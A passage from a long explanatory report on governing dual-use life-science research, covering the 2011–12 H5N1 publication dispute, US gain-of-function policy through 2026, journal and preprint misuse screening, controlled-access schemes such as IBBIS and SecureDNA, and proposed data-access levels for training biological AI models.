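Her reply is fairly convincing on procedure. A member who objects to the speakers should normally do so before the meeting, though he had only eight days to do it. Her reply is weaker on conflicts of interest, because the board's members could be impartial even if the specialists who advised them were not, and members without a background in flu research had to rely on those specialists. Two senior officials are also a poor substitute for people who collect and test samples. The briefing was classified, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement about it.

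Even if Osterholm was right about the agenda, the vote might have gone the same way. He voted for one of the papers, and the other passed by a margin of six, so three members would have had to switch sides just to produce a tie.

### The Dutch export licence

Dutch officials decided that Fouchier also needed an export licence to send the manuscript to an American journal, because European Union rules require one for goods and know-how with both civilian and military uses. He applied under protest in April 2012, and the government granted the licence that month.

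Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that Ron Fouchier had never needed an export licence to publish his H5N1 paper. The EU export rules exempt basic scientific research and information that is already public. In September 2013, a court in Haarlem read those exemptions narrowly and ruled for the government. An appeals court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether researchers need a licence to publish work of this kind.

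The journals could have ignored the US advisory board's advice, but Fouchier would have risked prosecution if he had published after the Dutch government refused him a licence. The licence did nothing to solve the problem of selective sharing, because it only controlled whether the manuscript could leave the country. Once *Science* had published the paper, anyone could read all of it.

### Why redaction failed

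The most immediate obstacle was that no organization had the authority to decide who qualified for access. A US agency could have checked American scientists, but many of the people who needed the details worked for foreign governments, some of which had poor relations with the United States. WHO had more standing with those governments but no system for checking individuals or punishing leaks.

Confidentiality also becomes harder to maintain as the number of recipients grows. If n people have the details and each independently has a probability p of leaking them in a given year, then:

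chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In a hypothetical case where each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the information in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with 50 recipients and about 86% with 2,000. A system that works for a few vaccine laboratories may therefore fail for a worldwide surveillance network.

The law made selective sharing even harder. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the US government generally leaves fundamental research unrestricted or classifies it. Classification would have kept the details from most of the foreign laboratories that needed them, and the government probably could not have classified a Dutch university's paper at all. Export rules generally exempt published information, but details withheld from publication can lose that exemption, so sending them to a foreign laboratory might require a licence. In this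 respect, publishing the details was legally simpler than sharing them with only a few hundred trusted scientists. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reports that people cited both US and Dutch export rules as obstacles.

The work was also no longer entirely secret. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board saw the manuscript. Journal editors, peer reviewers, board members, officials and the participants in Geneva then read one or both papers. Some of the Geneva participants noted that the teams had not used new methods, so knowledgeable scientists could work out what an editor had removed.

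Earlier talks and peer review are a weaker reason for abandoning redaction than they seem, because people who hear a talk do not get the full paper and reviewers are used to keeping manuscripts confidential. Redaction could still have slowed down less skilled readers, who worried Osterholm more than the specialists did. But it could not have protected the details for long from anyone already working in the field.

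The revisions to the manuscripts explain part of the board's reversal but not the failure to find a way of sharing the details, because the Geneva participants had already rejected redaction before the board reviewed the revised papers. If the revisions made the papers look much less dangerous, as the majority thought, the board might have recommended publication even if there had been a good system for sharing the details. The second vote is therefore not a clear test of whether redaction is worthwhile.

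Even without a sharing system, the board could have advised the journals to withhold the details from everyone instead of recommending publication. The six members who opposed communicating Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions were prepared to accept that, but the other 12 were not, partly because health agencies wanted the details. The board also worried that countries where H5N1 was circulating would think the United States was hiding information that could protect them.

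### A warning list for surveillance laboratories

Flu surveillance requires much more detailed knowledge of a virus than using bamboo screens to protect people from Nipah does. To check the genome of a virus from a sick bird for warning signs, a laboratory needs to know which genetic changes earlier research has linked to a greater threat. With only the redacted papers, the laboratory would have known that such changes existed but not how to recognize them.

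The minority doubted that the details would help much in practice. Changes that arise in a laboratory may not match those in nature, and laboratories that focus on a few known changes might overlook others. Surveillance in 2012 was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. Osterholm added that UN food and agriculture experts and others had told him the data would not fundamentally change their work without major new resources.

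These are good reasons to expect modest benefits, but they don't show that the details were useless. The majority said only that the data "may" improve surveillance, and that scientists still had to test the idea.

Health agencies, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, later took the majority's reasoning further. They gathered genetic changes from many H5N1 studies into public inventories, so that surveillance laboratories could check a new sequence without searching the literature. These inventories contained the same general kind of findings that the board had wanted to keep out of two papers in 2011.

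The inventories save time and direct attention to what matters, two of the ways a collection can be more dangerous than its parts. Publishing them was still reasonable. The people who needed them worked in many countries and might have to act quickly during an outbreak, so a slow approval process would have defeated the purpose. The source papers were also already public, so an inventory added less for someone who knew the field, though it may have added more for someone new to it.

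The decision shows that the agencies expected laboratories to use the inventories, but it is not evidence that the inventories have helped any laboratory detect a threat sooner or that nobody has misused them.

### US oversight from 2012 to 2024

In March 2012, Representative Jim Sensenbrenner asked the White House why the board had not examined the work for possible misuse until the experiments were over, according to CIDRAP News' *Details of H5N1 study spark queries from congressman, experts* (2012). The board agreed that reviewers should identify such research early. Once a manuscript exists, several people already know the results, and the only remaining choice is how widely to share them.

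The government issued its first policy on DURC on March 29, 2012, the day the board began its second review. The policy told federal agencies to check the research they funded for projects that involved any of 15 pathogens and toxins and could produce any of seven worrying outcomes. If a project met the definition of DURC, the agency had to assess its risks and agree on safeguards, which could include limits on what the researchers published, when they published it and who could read it.

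If those safeguards were not enough, an agency could ask the researchers to redact their papers voluntarily, an approach that had just failed with the H5N1 papers. It could also classify the research, or refuse or end funding. The board called again that week for a way to share redacted details, but the policy did not create one.

The policy also created a collection of information about dangerous research. Agencies had to report to the president's homeland security adviser how many DURC projects they had, sorted by pathogen and type of experiment, with a summary of the risks and safeguards. The reports did not have to name individual projects, which was sensible because the White House needed to know how much of this work agencies were funding and would have gained little from a central list of titles.

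A 2014 policy gave research institutions more responsibility for finding such work. In October of that year, the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research on flu and two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in 2017, when it adopted a separate review for research that might create pathogens able to cause a pandemic.

The 2024 policy combined these reviews into one system and covered many more pathogens. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025.

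### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

On May 5, 2025, one day before the new system was to begin, President Trump signed the executive order against dangerous gain-of-function research, which required officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. NIH's *Implementation Update*, issued two days later, encouraged researchers to examine their own projects. By June 18, NIH (2025) had announced that it would end funding and other support for research covered by the order.

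The US Government issued the replacement policy on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for research that meets the government's definition of dangerous gain of function, whereas earlier rules had mostly required extra review. Projects that might meet the definition can receive federal money only after a new independent board has reviewed them. Researchers who discover during a project that their work may be dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognize and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

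The new policy drops the fixed list of pathogens in earlier rules and asks researchers to judge the risk of any biological agent. This could catch dangerous work on pathogens that nobody thought to list, but it makes it less clear which work the policy covers. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 remain on hold and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime supporter of stricter oversight, who thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict.

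Microbiologists have objected to the ban itself. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather fund safer facilities and training than prohibit research that might help detect and treat disease.

The H5N1 experiments would probably be ineligible for federal funding today, because the policy's list of outcomes includes making a pathogen more transmissible and changing which species it can infect. It also includes recreating extinct pathogens, which would cover the 1918 flu work that the board reviewed in 2005. For US-funded research, the government therefore now makes the decision when the work is proposed instead of after the manuscript is finished.

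A journal could still receive a similar paper from a laboratory with private or foreign funding. Under the 2026 policy, journals "should consider" setting up reviews for potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and editors could examine such manuscripts more strictly, but these decisions are left to the journals. Researchers may have to include controls on sharing information in their safety plans, but the policy does not create the controlled-access system that the board requested in 2012.

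The new reviews will also produce a more sensitive collection than the 2012 reports did. Funding agencies must send the independent board detailed risk assessments of the potentially dangerous projects they are considering. Institutions must also report any such work funded from other sources to a federal agency each year. The government will accumulate a record of many of the country's most worrying experiments, including proposals that never went ahead. The independent board must publish an annual report on its recommendations but leave out anything that might compromise security. The reviews require the underlying files, so the government will have to protect them for as long as it keeps them.

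Much of this system was not yet running in late 2026. The policy gives agencies two different deadlines for issuing their detailed instructions, 120 days in one place (November 17, 2026) and 180 days in another (January 16, 2027). NIH used the earlier deadline in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) and said that projects already flagged would stay paused until its own requirements were ready. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for researchers, still showed no such requirements from NIH and described the flagged projects as paused.

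## What journals decided when they reviewed papers for misuse

Journal editors and reviewers usually decide for themselves whether a paper is too dangerous to publish. Very few disputed papers reach a government advisory board, as the H5N1 manuscripts did. Two large publishers flagged fewer than one manuscript in 2,000 for possible misuse and rejected none of them for that reason. It is hard to tell from these numbers whether dangerous papers are rare or reviewers miss them.

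### How the review works

In early 2003, just over a year after the anthrax letter attacks in the United States, 32 editors, mostly from American journals, agreed on voluntary guidelines to modify or reject a paper if "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits". Rappert (2014) points out in *Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?* that journals and funders with such rules said little in public about how to make that comparison.

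The American Society for Microbiology publishes 16 journals, including the *Journal of Virology*. Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023), in *Biorisk Management Case Study*, describe how it reviews manuscripts:

- Software searches each manuscript for worrying words and phrases, including the names of select agents.
- People also assess the manuscript using a set of questions about its potential for misuse.
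- If either check raises a concern, the editor-in-chief reviews the manuscript.
- The editor-in-chief can refer it to a committee that includes current and former members of the NSABB.

*The Biorisk Management Casebook* (Greene, Brink and colleagues, 2023) reports that the society's committee decides by majority vote, while reviewers at *Science* have to reach a consensus. The choice of rule can affect the outcome. If the NSABB had needed a consensus, it could not have approved the H5N1 paper that split its members.

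A keyword search takes little effort, but the studies that Godbold and colleagues identified show that dangerous work need not involve a select agent. The process therefore depends heavily on the people who answer the questions. Several of the society's staff members once served on the NSABB. Many of the organizations that Greene and colleagues studied felt fortunate to have the experts they consult and suspected others would struggle to find similar help.

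### What the reviews found

Most of the available figures come from Rappert, who gathered them from publications and the organizations themselves. Some cover research proposals sent to the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity.

| Organization | Period | Number reviewed | Flagged | Rejected over misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology | A sample from after the 2003 guidelines | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | 0 |
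| Nature Publishing Group | 2005 to 2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust | Up to the end of 2006 | Not reported | 3 proposals | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust | 2009 to early 2014 | Not reported | 2 proposals | 0 |

The microbiology society gave extra biosecurity review to about one manuscript in 5,300, and *Nature*'s publisher flagged about one in 2,600. Gordon and colleagues report that, as of February 2023, the society had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, though it had published some with accompanying editorials. The Wellcome Trust turned down the two later proposals, but because of their scientific quality rather than dual-use concerns.

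The numbers are too small to show that publishers never reject a flagged paper. If *Nature*'s publisher rejected one flagged paper in ten on average, it would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting none of 28.

No publisher appears to have released a newer count along with the number of manuscripts it reviewed. Rappert complained in 2014 that such records were too patchy to learn from. In 2025, *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* still argued that data on reviewers' judgments are "critical" to improving the process.

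Journals occasionally reject papers for security reasons. Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, mention one that turned down manuscripts on smallpox and anthrax, though they don't say when. Editors have also persuaded authors to remove or change details on several occasions, according to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a 2014 article. The journals published those papers, so a count of rejections doesn't include them.

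Most journals may not look for misuse. Researchers at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences surveyed 400 randomly chosen life-science journals, and 155 replied. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that 12 of those (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use papers, and nine (5.8%) had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. If none of the journals that didn't reply had a policy, the share among all 400 would be 3%. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term, and another seemed to think a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

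### Why journals flag and reject so few papers

One explanation is that very little research is dangerous. Investigators at NIH examined 734 research registrations submitted to its biosafety committee between 2004 and 2008. They flagged about 12 (1.6%) as possible research of concern. After a closer look, they concluded that nobody could readily use any of the results to harm the public.

But reviewers may also miss a lot. Another NIH team read 3,444 research summaries from 2009 and, in a first screening, flagged 2.9% as having dual-use potential. At that rate, *Nature*'s publisher would have flagged about 2,100 submissions, roughly 77 times as many as it did. The two groups probably applied different standards, and closer review might have cleared most of the extra papers, as it cleared most of the registrations. The gap suggests that journals took a second look at far fewer papers than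 they could have, but it doesn't show that they published many dangerous ones.

Imperiale and Casadevall (2018) argue in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* that the words "reasonably anticipated" in the US definition of DURC are too subjective for most scientists, reviewers and editors to apply. Both were founding members of the NSABB, which wrote the definition. A virologist, for example, may fully understand an experiment's results without knowing who might want to misuse them.

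Rappert adds that reviewers usually assume research will bring benefits, even distant ones, but expect someone to demonstrate the risk. Since nobody has a reliable method for estimating that risk, reviewers nearly always decide that the benefits outweigh it. This could explain why journals publish the papers they flag, even if some of those papers are dangerous.

Editors may also think rejection is pointless because, as Imperiale and Casadevall note, authors can turn to a preprint server or to a predatory journal, which will publish almost anything for a fee. This is a good reason not to reject a paper, but it doesn't explain why editors flag so few, because an editor can ask for advice without rejecting the paper. It also explains little about the figures from 2005 to 2008, since bioRxiv did not open until 2013, though authors could still have tried another journal or posted the paper on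 their own websites.

Some researchers hold back before submitting anything to a journal. In a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, nearly one in six said they had changed their research because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, and people who worry about misuse were probably more likely to answer, so the true share may be much lower. Even so, some of the most worrying results may never have reached an editor.

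Dangerous papers are probably rare, and reviewers probably miss some of them. Publishers could estimate how often this happens by giving reviewers a mixed set of papers that experts have already assessed and counting how many of the worrying ones the reviewers flag. No publisher appears to have reported such a test.

### Rappert's argument about single papers

Rappert's most important objection is that reviewers look at one paper or proposal at a time. To call a paper dangerous, they have to separate what it adds from what scientists already knew. But most research builds on earlier work, so someone can nearly always reply that previous papers had already pointed the same way, and the less a paper adds, the harder it is to justify stopping it.

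Suppose a harmful project requires ten findings, and ten papers each report a different one. A journal that intervenes only when a single paper reports at least three of the findings would publish all ten papers, and so release every finding the project requires.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares such findings to pieces of a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when many of the others are still unknown, and the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous. In the example, the tenth finding is therefore more dangerous than the first, even if they are equally hard to discover, but a reviewer who doesn't know about the other nine can't tell.

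By the same reasoning, a reviewer who asks only what is new would consider a survey of all ten findings harmless, because it contains no new finding. Yet the survey would save its readers the whole search and might show them for the first time that the findings fit together. Rappert was writing about programs of research, but his point applies even more strongly to surveys.

He suggests assessing whole lines of research, ideally when funders decide which to support. His example is the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus. The two papers that caused debate in 2005 followed a long series of funded and published studies, so officials could have considered the aim of this research years before the journals received the results.

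This would give reviewers a better view, but a funder sees only the work it pays for, and several funders may each support part of a line of research. Anyone who wanted to judge the whole line would have to gather the papers and summarize what they show together. That summary would itself be the kind of collection that journals are poorly equipped to judge, and its author would need a plan for keeping it safe.

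### The 2005 paper on the milk supply

The clearest case of a journal judging a synthesis of existing information involved a paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University. They mathematically modeled a terrorist attack on the US milk supply with botulinum toxin, a potent nerve poison, and estimated how many people it might harm under different conditions. Much of the information behind the model was already on the internet.

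The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* gave the paper the special review that the 2003 guidelines call for and planned to publish it on May 25, 2005. *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reports that the journal postponed publication when the US health department objected. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the department, wrote that the paper gave detailed information about weak points in the supply chain. In his view, publication "could have very serious public health and national security consequences", according to HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism*. The journal considered the objection and published the paper about five weeks late, without substantive changes.

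Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, defended the decision in an accompanying editorial, writing that openly publishing such analysis "can make the nation safer". He also said that all the information in the paper that would be important to a terrorist was already available on the web, as quoted in Fox News' *Report Terrorists May Target Milk Supply*. Wein argued that publishing weaknesses helps the government fix them and lets the public press officials who are slow to act. He saw no sign that the food industry or the government had begun to take deliberate attacks seriously.

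Alberts's point about the web is weaker than it sounds, because it applies only to the individual facts. The paper's main contribution was to combine them into estimates that the sources presumably did not contain. If combining the facts had added nothing, the paper would have been little use to defenders either. A better test would have compared the finished model with what a capable reader could have worked out from the same sources.

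The paper might have passed that test too. An estimate of the possible harm can help officials decide how much to spend on prevention, while an attacker would still have to obtain the toxin, which the model assumes has already happened. In a critique posted by the Federation of American Scientists, Milton Leitenberg and George Smith rejected the health department's view that the paper was a roadmap for terrorists. They called it a mathematical model based on a thin assumption about what terrorists can do. If they were right, the paper was less dangerous than officials feared, but its estimates were also less useful to defenders.

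The dispute also showed that the people who decide whether to publish would not have to deal with an attack. A health department spokesman said that his department, not the Academy, would have to handle any dire consequences. This is a good reason to hear from officials before publication, as the journal did, but not to give them the final word, because Wein's criticism was partly aimed at the government and agencies have an interest in keeping their failures quiet.

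Elisa Harris, an arms control analyst at the University of Maryland, concluded that the 2003 guidelines were "not sufficient" and that journals needed real criteria for assessing a manuscript. Alberts suggested that the NSABB, which was about to hold its first meeting, use the paper as a case study.

### The 2013 paper with a missing sequence

Eight years later, researchers asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to publish their findings without a toxin's genetic sequence. They believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralize, and they had consulted several federal agencies before making the request. The journal agreed and promised to keep the sequence confidential until an antitoxin was available.

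The sequence was much easier to withhold than the information in the milk paper because it was a single item, it was not yet public, and the researchers controlled it. Doctors and health officials could still learn about the possible threat from the rest of the paper. The milk paper had no equivalent item to remove, because its facts were scattered across public sources and the sensitive part was the analysis.

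But withholding the sequence because there was no treatment also prevented other scientists from verifying the result or starting work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the bacterium, they found that existing antitoxins did work against the toxin. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution about an information hazard can get in the way of assessing it.

The researchers' decision was still reasonable given what they knew. If they had been right, publishing the sequence could have helped someone make a poison with no treatment, and nobody could have taken it back. But they let too few others examine the evidence. Several independent laboratories could have tested the toxin early on and might have corrected the error without making the sequence public.

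### How preprint servers screen papers

A preprint server has less time and less information than a journal, because it posts papers before peer review. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, compared the public policies of three servers:

- **medRxiv**, which posts clinical research, screens for material that could endanger patients or the public, including dual-use studies. It used to decline work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic but made an exception for the COVID-19 virus.
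- **bioRxiv** screens for health and biosecurity risks but did not publicly explain what counts as one. Smith and Sandbrink found several papers there on engineering viruses, which suggested a fairly permissive standard.
- **arXiv**, which includes some quantitative biology, moderates submissions, but its description of the process did not mention security, safety or dual use.

Sever (2026), in *The Story behind the Science*, gives a more recent account of bioRxiv and medRxiv, which he helped found. Staff classify papers that raise dual-use concerns as "better after peer review", so the servers decline them and leave the decision to a journal. During the COVID-19 pandemic, three outside scientists agreed to advise on papers that staff were unsure about. Sever writes that there were few problems in the end, but he gives no number.

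This policy gives doubtful papers a second review, but by journals that have almost always published such work. It also depends on staff noticing the problem. GPT-4.1 later flagged 232 preprints, all of which had passed bioRxiv's screening, though many of those flags may be wrong. bioRxiv told Greene and colleagues in an interview that it had been unsure what range of expertise such screening needs.

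A refusal by one preprint server may not keep a paper from appearing on another. Smith and Sandbrink know of at least one paper that bioRxiv declined over public health concerns and that later appeared on arXiv. If five servers each independently refused a dangerous paper 80% of the time, an author who tried all five would still get it posted about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

Smith and Sandbrink propose that when one server flags a paper, the others should agree not to post it until it has passed suitable peer review. In the example, the other servers would then follow the first refusal, so they would stop at least 80% of such papers. Biology has few large preprint servers, which makes an agreement feasible. But the servers would have to tell one another which manuscripts they had flagged. Because that shared record would contain unpublished work that reviewers considered dangerous, it would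 be more sensitive than a list of public preprints.

### Review articles and surveys written by AI

bioRxiv and medRxiv have excluded opinion pieces and reviews from the start. Sever explains that the founders wanted to avoid subjective decisions and keep quality high, so the rule has nothing to do with security. It would still exclude a narrative digest of dangerous papers, but probably not a scored list presented as a research article with methods and results, or a mathematical model like the one in the milk paper.

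The American Society for Microbiology's keyword search should catch a review article that names a select agent, but it is harder to judge whether the article reveals a connection that its sources do not.

The closest thing to a policy on such work is RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, which one of RAND's research centers wrote. It deals with information rather than laboratory materials, so it can cover a report written entirely at a desk. Researchers assess a project before, during and after the work, and an independent group checks their judgment. The center may let a high-risk project continue but limit what it publishes, and it may stop an extremely risky one. The framework applies only to the center's own studies, although RAND hopes other institutions will adapt it.

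No journal or preprint server appears to have a misuse policy specifically for AI-written surveys. Smith and Sandbrink suggest that servers and data repositories require authors to declare that their material has no dual-use potential. Such a declaration is less reliable for an AI-written survey, because the person who signs it may not have noticed an inference the model added. Someone can also post a survey on a personal website, where no editor will review it.

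During the pandemic, bioRxiv and medRxiv received many dubious papers that used only computer predictions to propose COVID-19 treatments. The servers declined the whole category instead of judging each paper. They could also decline any ranked lists of hazardous research they receive, so their staff would not have to decide how dangerous each list was.

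## Controlled access and lists that can be searched but not read

In 2012, nobody could find an organization to pass the withheld details of the H5N1 papers to trusted scientists. When *Science* published a paper on DNA-order screening in October 2025, a nonprofit took on this role. It keeps the paper's most sensitive data and gives them only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked, an arrangement known as controlled access. Everyone who qualifies still gets a copy of the data. Other systems avoid handing out copies by letting people query a collection without reading it.

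### A nonprofit that holds one paper's data

Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known hazards and check who the customer is. The *Science* paper reported that screening software had missed some harmful proteins redesigned with AI, and that updates helped it catch more of them. The researchers, from Microsoft and several partners, kept the findings confidential until screening companies had the updates.

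They then had to decide what to print, and the experts they consulted disagreed. Some wanted everything published so that others could reproduce the work, while others urged restraint. When the team submitted a manuscript without the most sensitive details, the peer reviewers asked for some of them. The team's solution was to place the details with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how people can get them:

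- Applicants give their name, affiliation and intended use.
- A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.
- Successful applicants sign an agreement, which includes a promise of confidentiality, before they receive anything.

Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, described the three tiers of material in a Microsoft Research podcast. The first contains protein sequences, the second adds the screening result for each sequence, and the third is the project's software. The second tier is a small example of an aggregation hazard, because the team thought the sequences and results together would help an attacker more than the sequences alone.

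To set the tiers, the team asked how much each kind of data would add to what someone could already do with public tools. This comparison was missing from the dispute over the 2005 milk paper. Making it led the researchers to include a lot of information in the final paper that they had left out of a December 2024 preprint.

IBBIS assumes that most applicants should get access and looks for reasons to refuse. Applicants need a reason for wanting the data and either a recognizable institution or a good explanation of why they don't have one. Rejected applicants receive a list of the reasons and can dispute them. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the program permanently. The arrangement also provides for declassifying material once the risk subsides and for a successor if IBBIS closes.

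The main drawback so far has been the time required. Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist on the project, said the first fix took a week or two and the first draft about a month. The team then spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out what to publish and how. Later teams could save much of that time by copying the arrangement, and Alexanian said IBBIS was already discussing similar schemes with other researchers.

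The scheme shows that authors, a journal and a nonprofit can agree on controlled access, which nobody managed in 2012. But IBBIS does not appear to have published how many people have applied, how many it has refused or how long applicants waited, so the scheme is not yet evidence that controlled access keeps out the right people or lets in enough of the others.

Its problem was also easier than the one the H5N1 papers posed. The researchers controlled the data, and the screening companies, which needed the findings most urgently, had received them privately more than a year before publication. Scientists who apply now can usually wait a few weeks, while a flu laboratory with a sick bird often can't.

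### How SecureDNA searches a list without revealing it

SecureDNA, a free screening system launched in late 2022, has to keep both customers' orders and its hazard database secret. An order may reveal unpublished research or a commercial product. The database contains the genetic material that experts consider dangerous, along with predicted variants. The system must check whether anything in the order is also in the database without revealing either one to the other side.

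*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes the design. In outline, it works like this:

1. The DNA maker's software divides the order into pieces of a fixed length and converts each piece into a number.
2. It disguises ("blinds") each number with a random value that it keeps to itself.
3. Separate computers called keyservers transform the blinded number with a secret key and send it back.
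4. The software removes its random value, which leaves the piece transformed by the key alone.
5. The database holds a list of hazards already transformed with the same key. It compares the values and reports any match.

An example with small numbers shows why the blinding can be removed after the key is applied. Each result is reduced to its remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose the piece of DNA has been converted to the number 4, the random value is 3 and the secret key is 5.

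- The DNA maker calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18, and sends 18 to the keyserver.
- The keyserver calculates 18⁵, which leaves 3, and sends back 3.
- The DNA maker calculates 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12.

Applying the key directly gives the same answer, since 4⁵ = 1,024 also leaves 12. Raising to the fourth power undoes the blinding because powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, and 3 × 4 = 12 is one more than 11. The keyserver received only the 18, and the DNA maker never learned that the key was 5. Anyone could break this small example by trying every key, but the real system uses numbers too large for that.

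The transformed list would offer little protection without a secret key, because anyone with a copy could transform their own guesses and check them against it in private. The key forces every check to go through the keyservers, which change the key often and answer only as many queries as the world's DNA makers could plausibly need. The reading rooms for chemical plants similarly limit how many scenarios one person can see.

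If there were only one keyserver, a thief who broke into it would have the key, and a breakdown would stop all screening. SecureDNA therefore splits the key across servers. In the toy example, two servers could hold the shares 2 and 3. One returns 18², which leaves a remainder of 2, and the other returns 18³, which leaves 13. Multiplying these gives 26, which leaves 3, just as before, although neither server held the full key, 5.

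In the full design, only a set number of the servers are needed to answer a query, so the rest can be offline. Suppose there are five servers and any three can answer. If each has a 1% chance of being offline at a given moment, the chance that too few are working is about one in 100,000. If each also has a 1% chance of a break-in, the chance that a thief gets three shares is the same. Both figures assume that the servers fail independently, but a mistake in software they all run could affect them all at once.

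Scientists decide what goes into SecureDNA's database, and almost nobody else can see it. A DNA maker learns only whether there is a match. The system can process exemptions, so a match does not have to stop a legitimate order. Independent researchers who analyzed the design found a weakness in how its parts confirmed one another's identity, though they did not break the cryptography. SecureDNA adopted the fix they recommended.

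Good cryptography can't make up for an incomplete database or a company that doesn't screen DNA orders. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (June 2026) describes most of this screening as voluntary and uneven, with no universal requirement to check every order to the same standard.

The same method would work less well for a monitor's list of dangerous papers, because a user could ask about every paper. The hypothetical corpus has only 50,000 papers, so 50,000 yes-or-no answers would reveal the whole list. A piece of DNA just 20 letters long, for example, has 4²⁰ possible forms, or about 1.1 trillion, which is too many to ask about. Limiting each user to 100 queries a month would mean one user needed about 42 years to check every paper. But an AI developer who wanted to remove the flagged papers from its training data would have to ask about all of them, and would end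 up with the list. The method would suit a journal much better, since it would only need to check a few manuscripts a week.

### Data levels for training AI

Sequence databases and experimental results can teach an AI model about viruses even if no person reads them. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposed restricting the small part of this data that could give models dangerous abilities. Axios compared the proposal to how institutions handle sensitive health records.

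*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a companion paper by several of the same researchers, sets out five biosecurity data levels (BDLs). These are unrelated to laboratory safety levels.

| Level | Data it would cover | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | The general makeup of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with records of use |
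| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Users with a verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than known natural strains | Users who have passed screening in advance |

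Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would cover only new data. Researchers would classify their own data before collecting it, a committee would review the decision by a fixed deadline, and scientists could appeal. Unlike most US research policies, the rules would also apply to private companies that take no government money.

For the upper levels, the researchers recommend trusted research environments. Users send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already work this way with patient records in systems such as OpenSAFELY in England. But those systems have rarely had to support training large AI models, which needs far more computing power.

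The evidence that such data matter comes partly from ESM3 and Evo 2, two biological AI models that did worse on tests about viruses when their developers left certain viral data out of the training. The researchers admit that many questions remain. They assume that data on what a virus does are more dangerous than its sequence alone, but some models can already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If that approach keeps improving, the levels will need to be revised.

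The draft definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 also use the words "reasonably anticipated", which the researchers, like Imperiale and Casadevall, criticize in US policy. The researchers expect the board to replace this wording with precise rules based on the family of virus, the traits studied and the quantity of data. A rule about quantity would treat aggregation as a hazard in itself, and the board would have to decide how much data is too much, much as Quist asked how many missile silos make a list secret.

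Outbreaks are the hardest case for access controls. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher, considers what would have happened in January 2020. Scientists shared the virus's first genome on January 10, and companies chose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the early research might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. The proposal allows exceptions during outbreaks, but a panel would have had to grant one before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

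The post presents this as an implementation problem, not a reason to reject the proposal, which seems right. One remedy would be to lift the restrictions automatically when health authorities report a new virus spreading among people, and let the panel restore them later for data that nobody had yet released. This rule would sometimes open data unnecessarily, and those releases would be permanent, but that risk may be better than a delay of several weeks at the start of a pandemic.

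Others want to control the AI tools as well as the data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes matching the checks on users to the risk of each tool. Managed access would also give developers a basis for overseeing how people use the tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), which compares the two proposals, notes that universities reward open release of research in promotion decisions. Scientists who restrict a tool may therefore hurt their own chances of promotion, while the benefits go to everyone else.

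### Two ways to release a safety test

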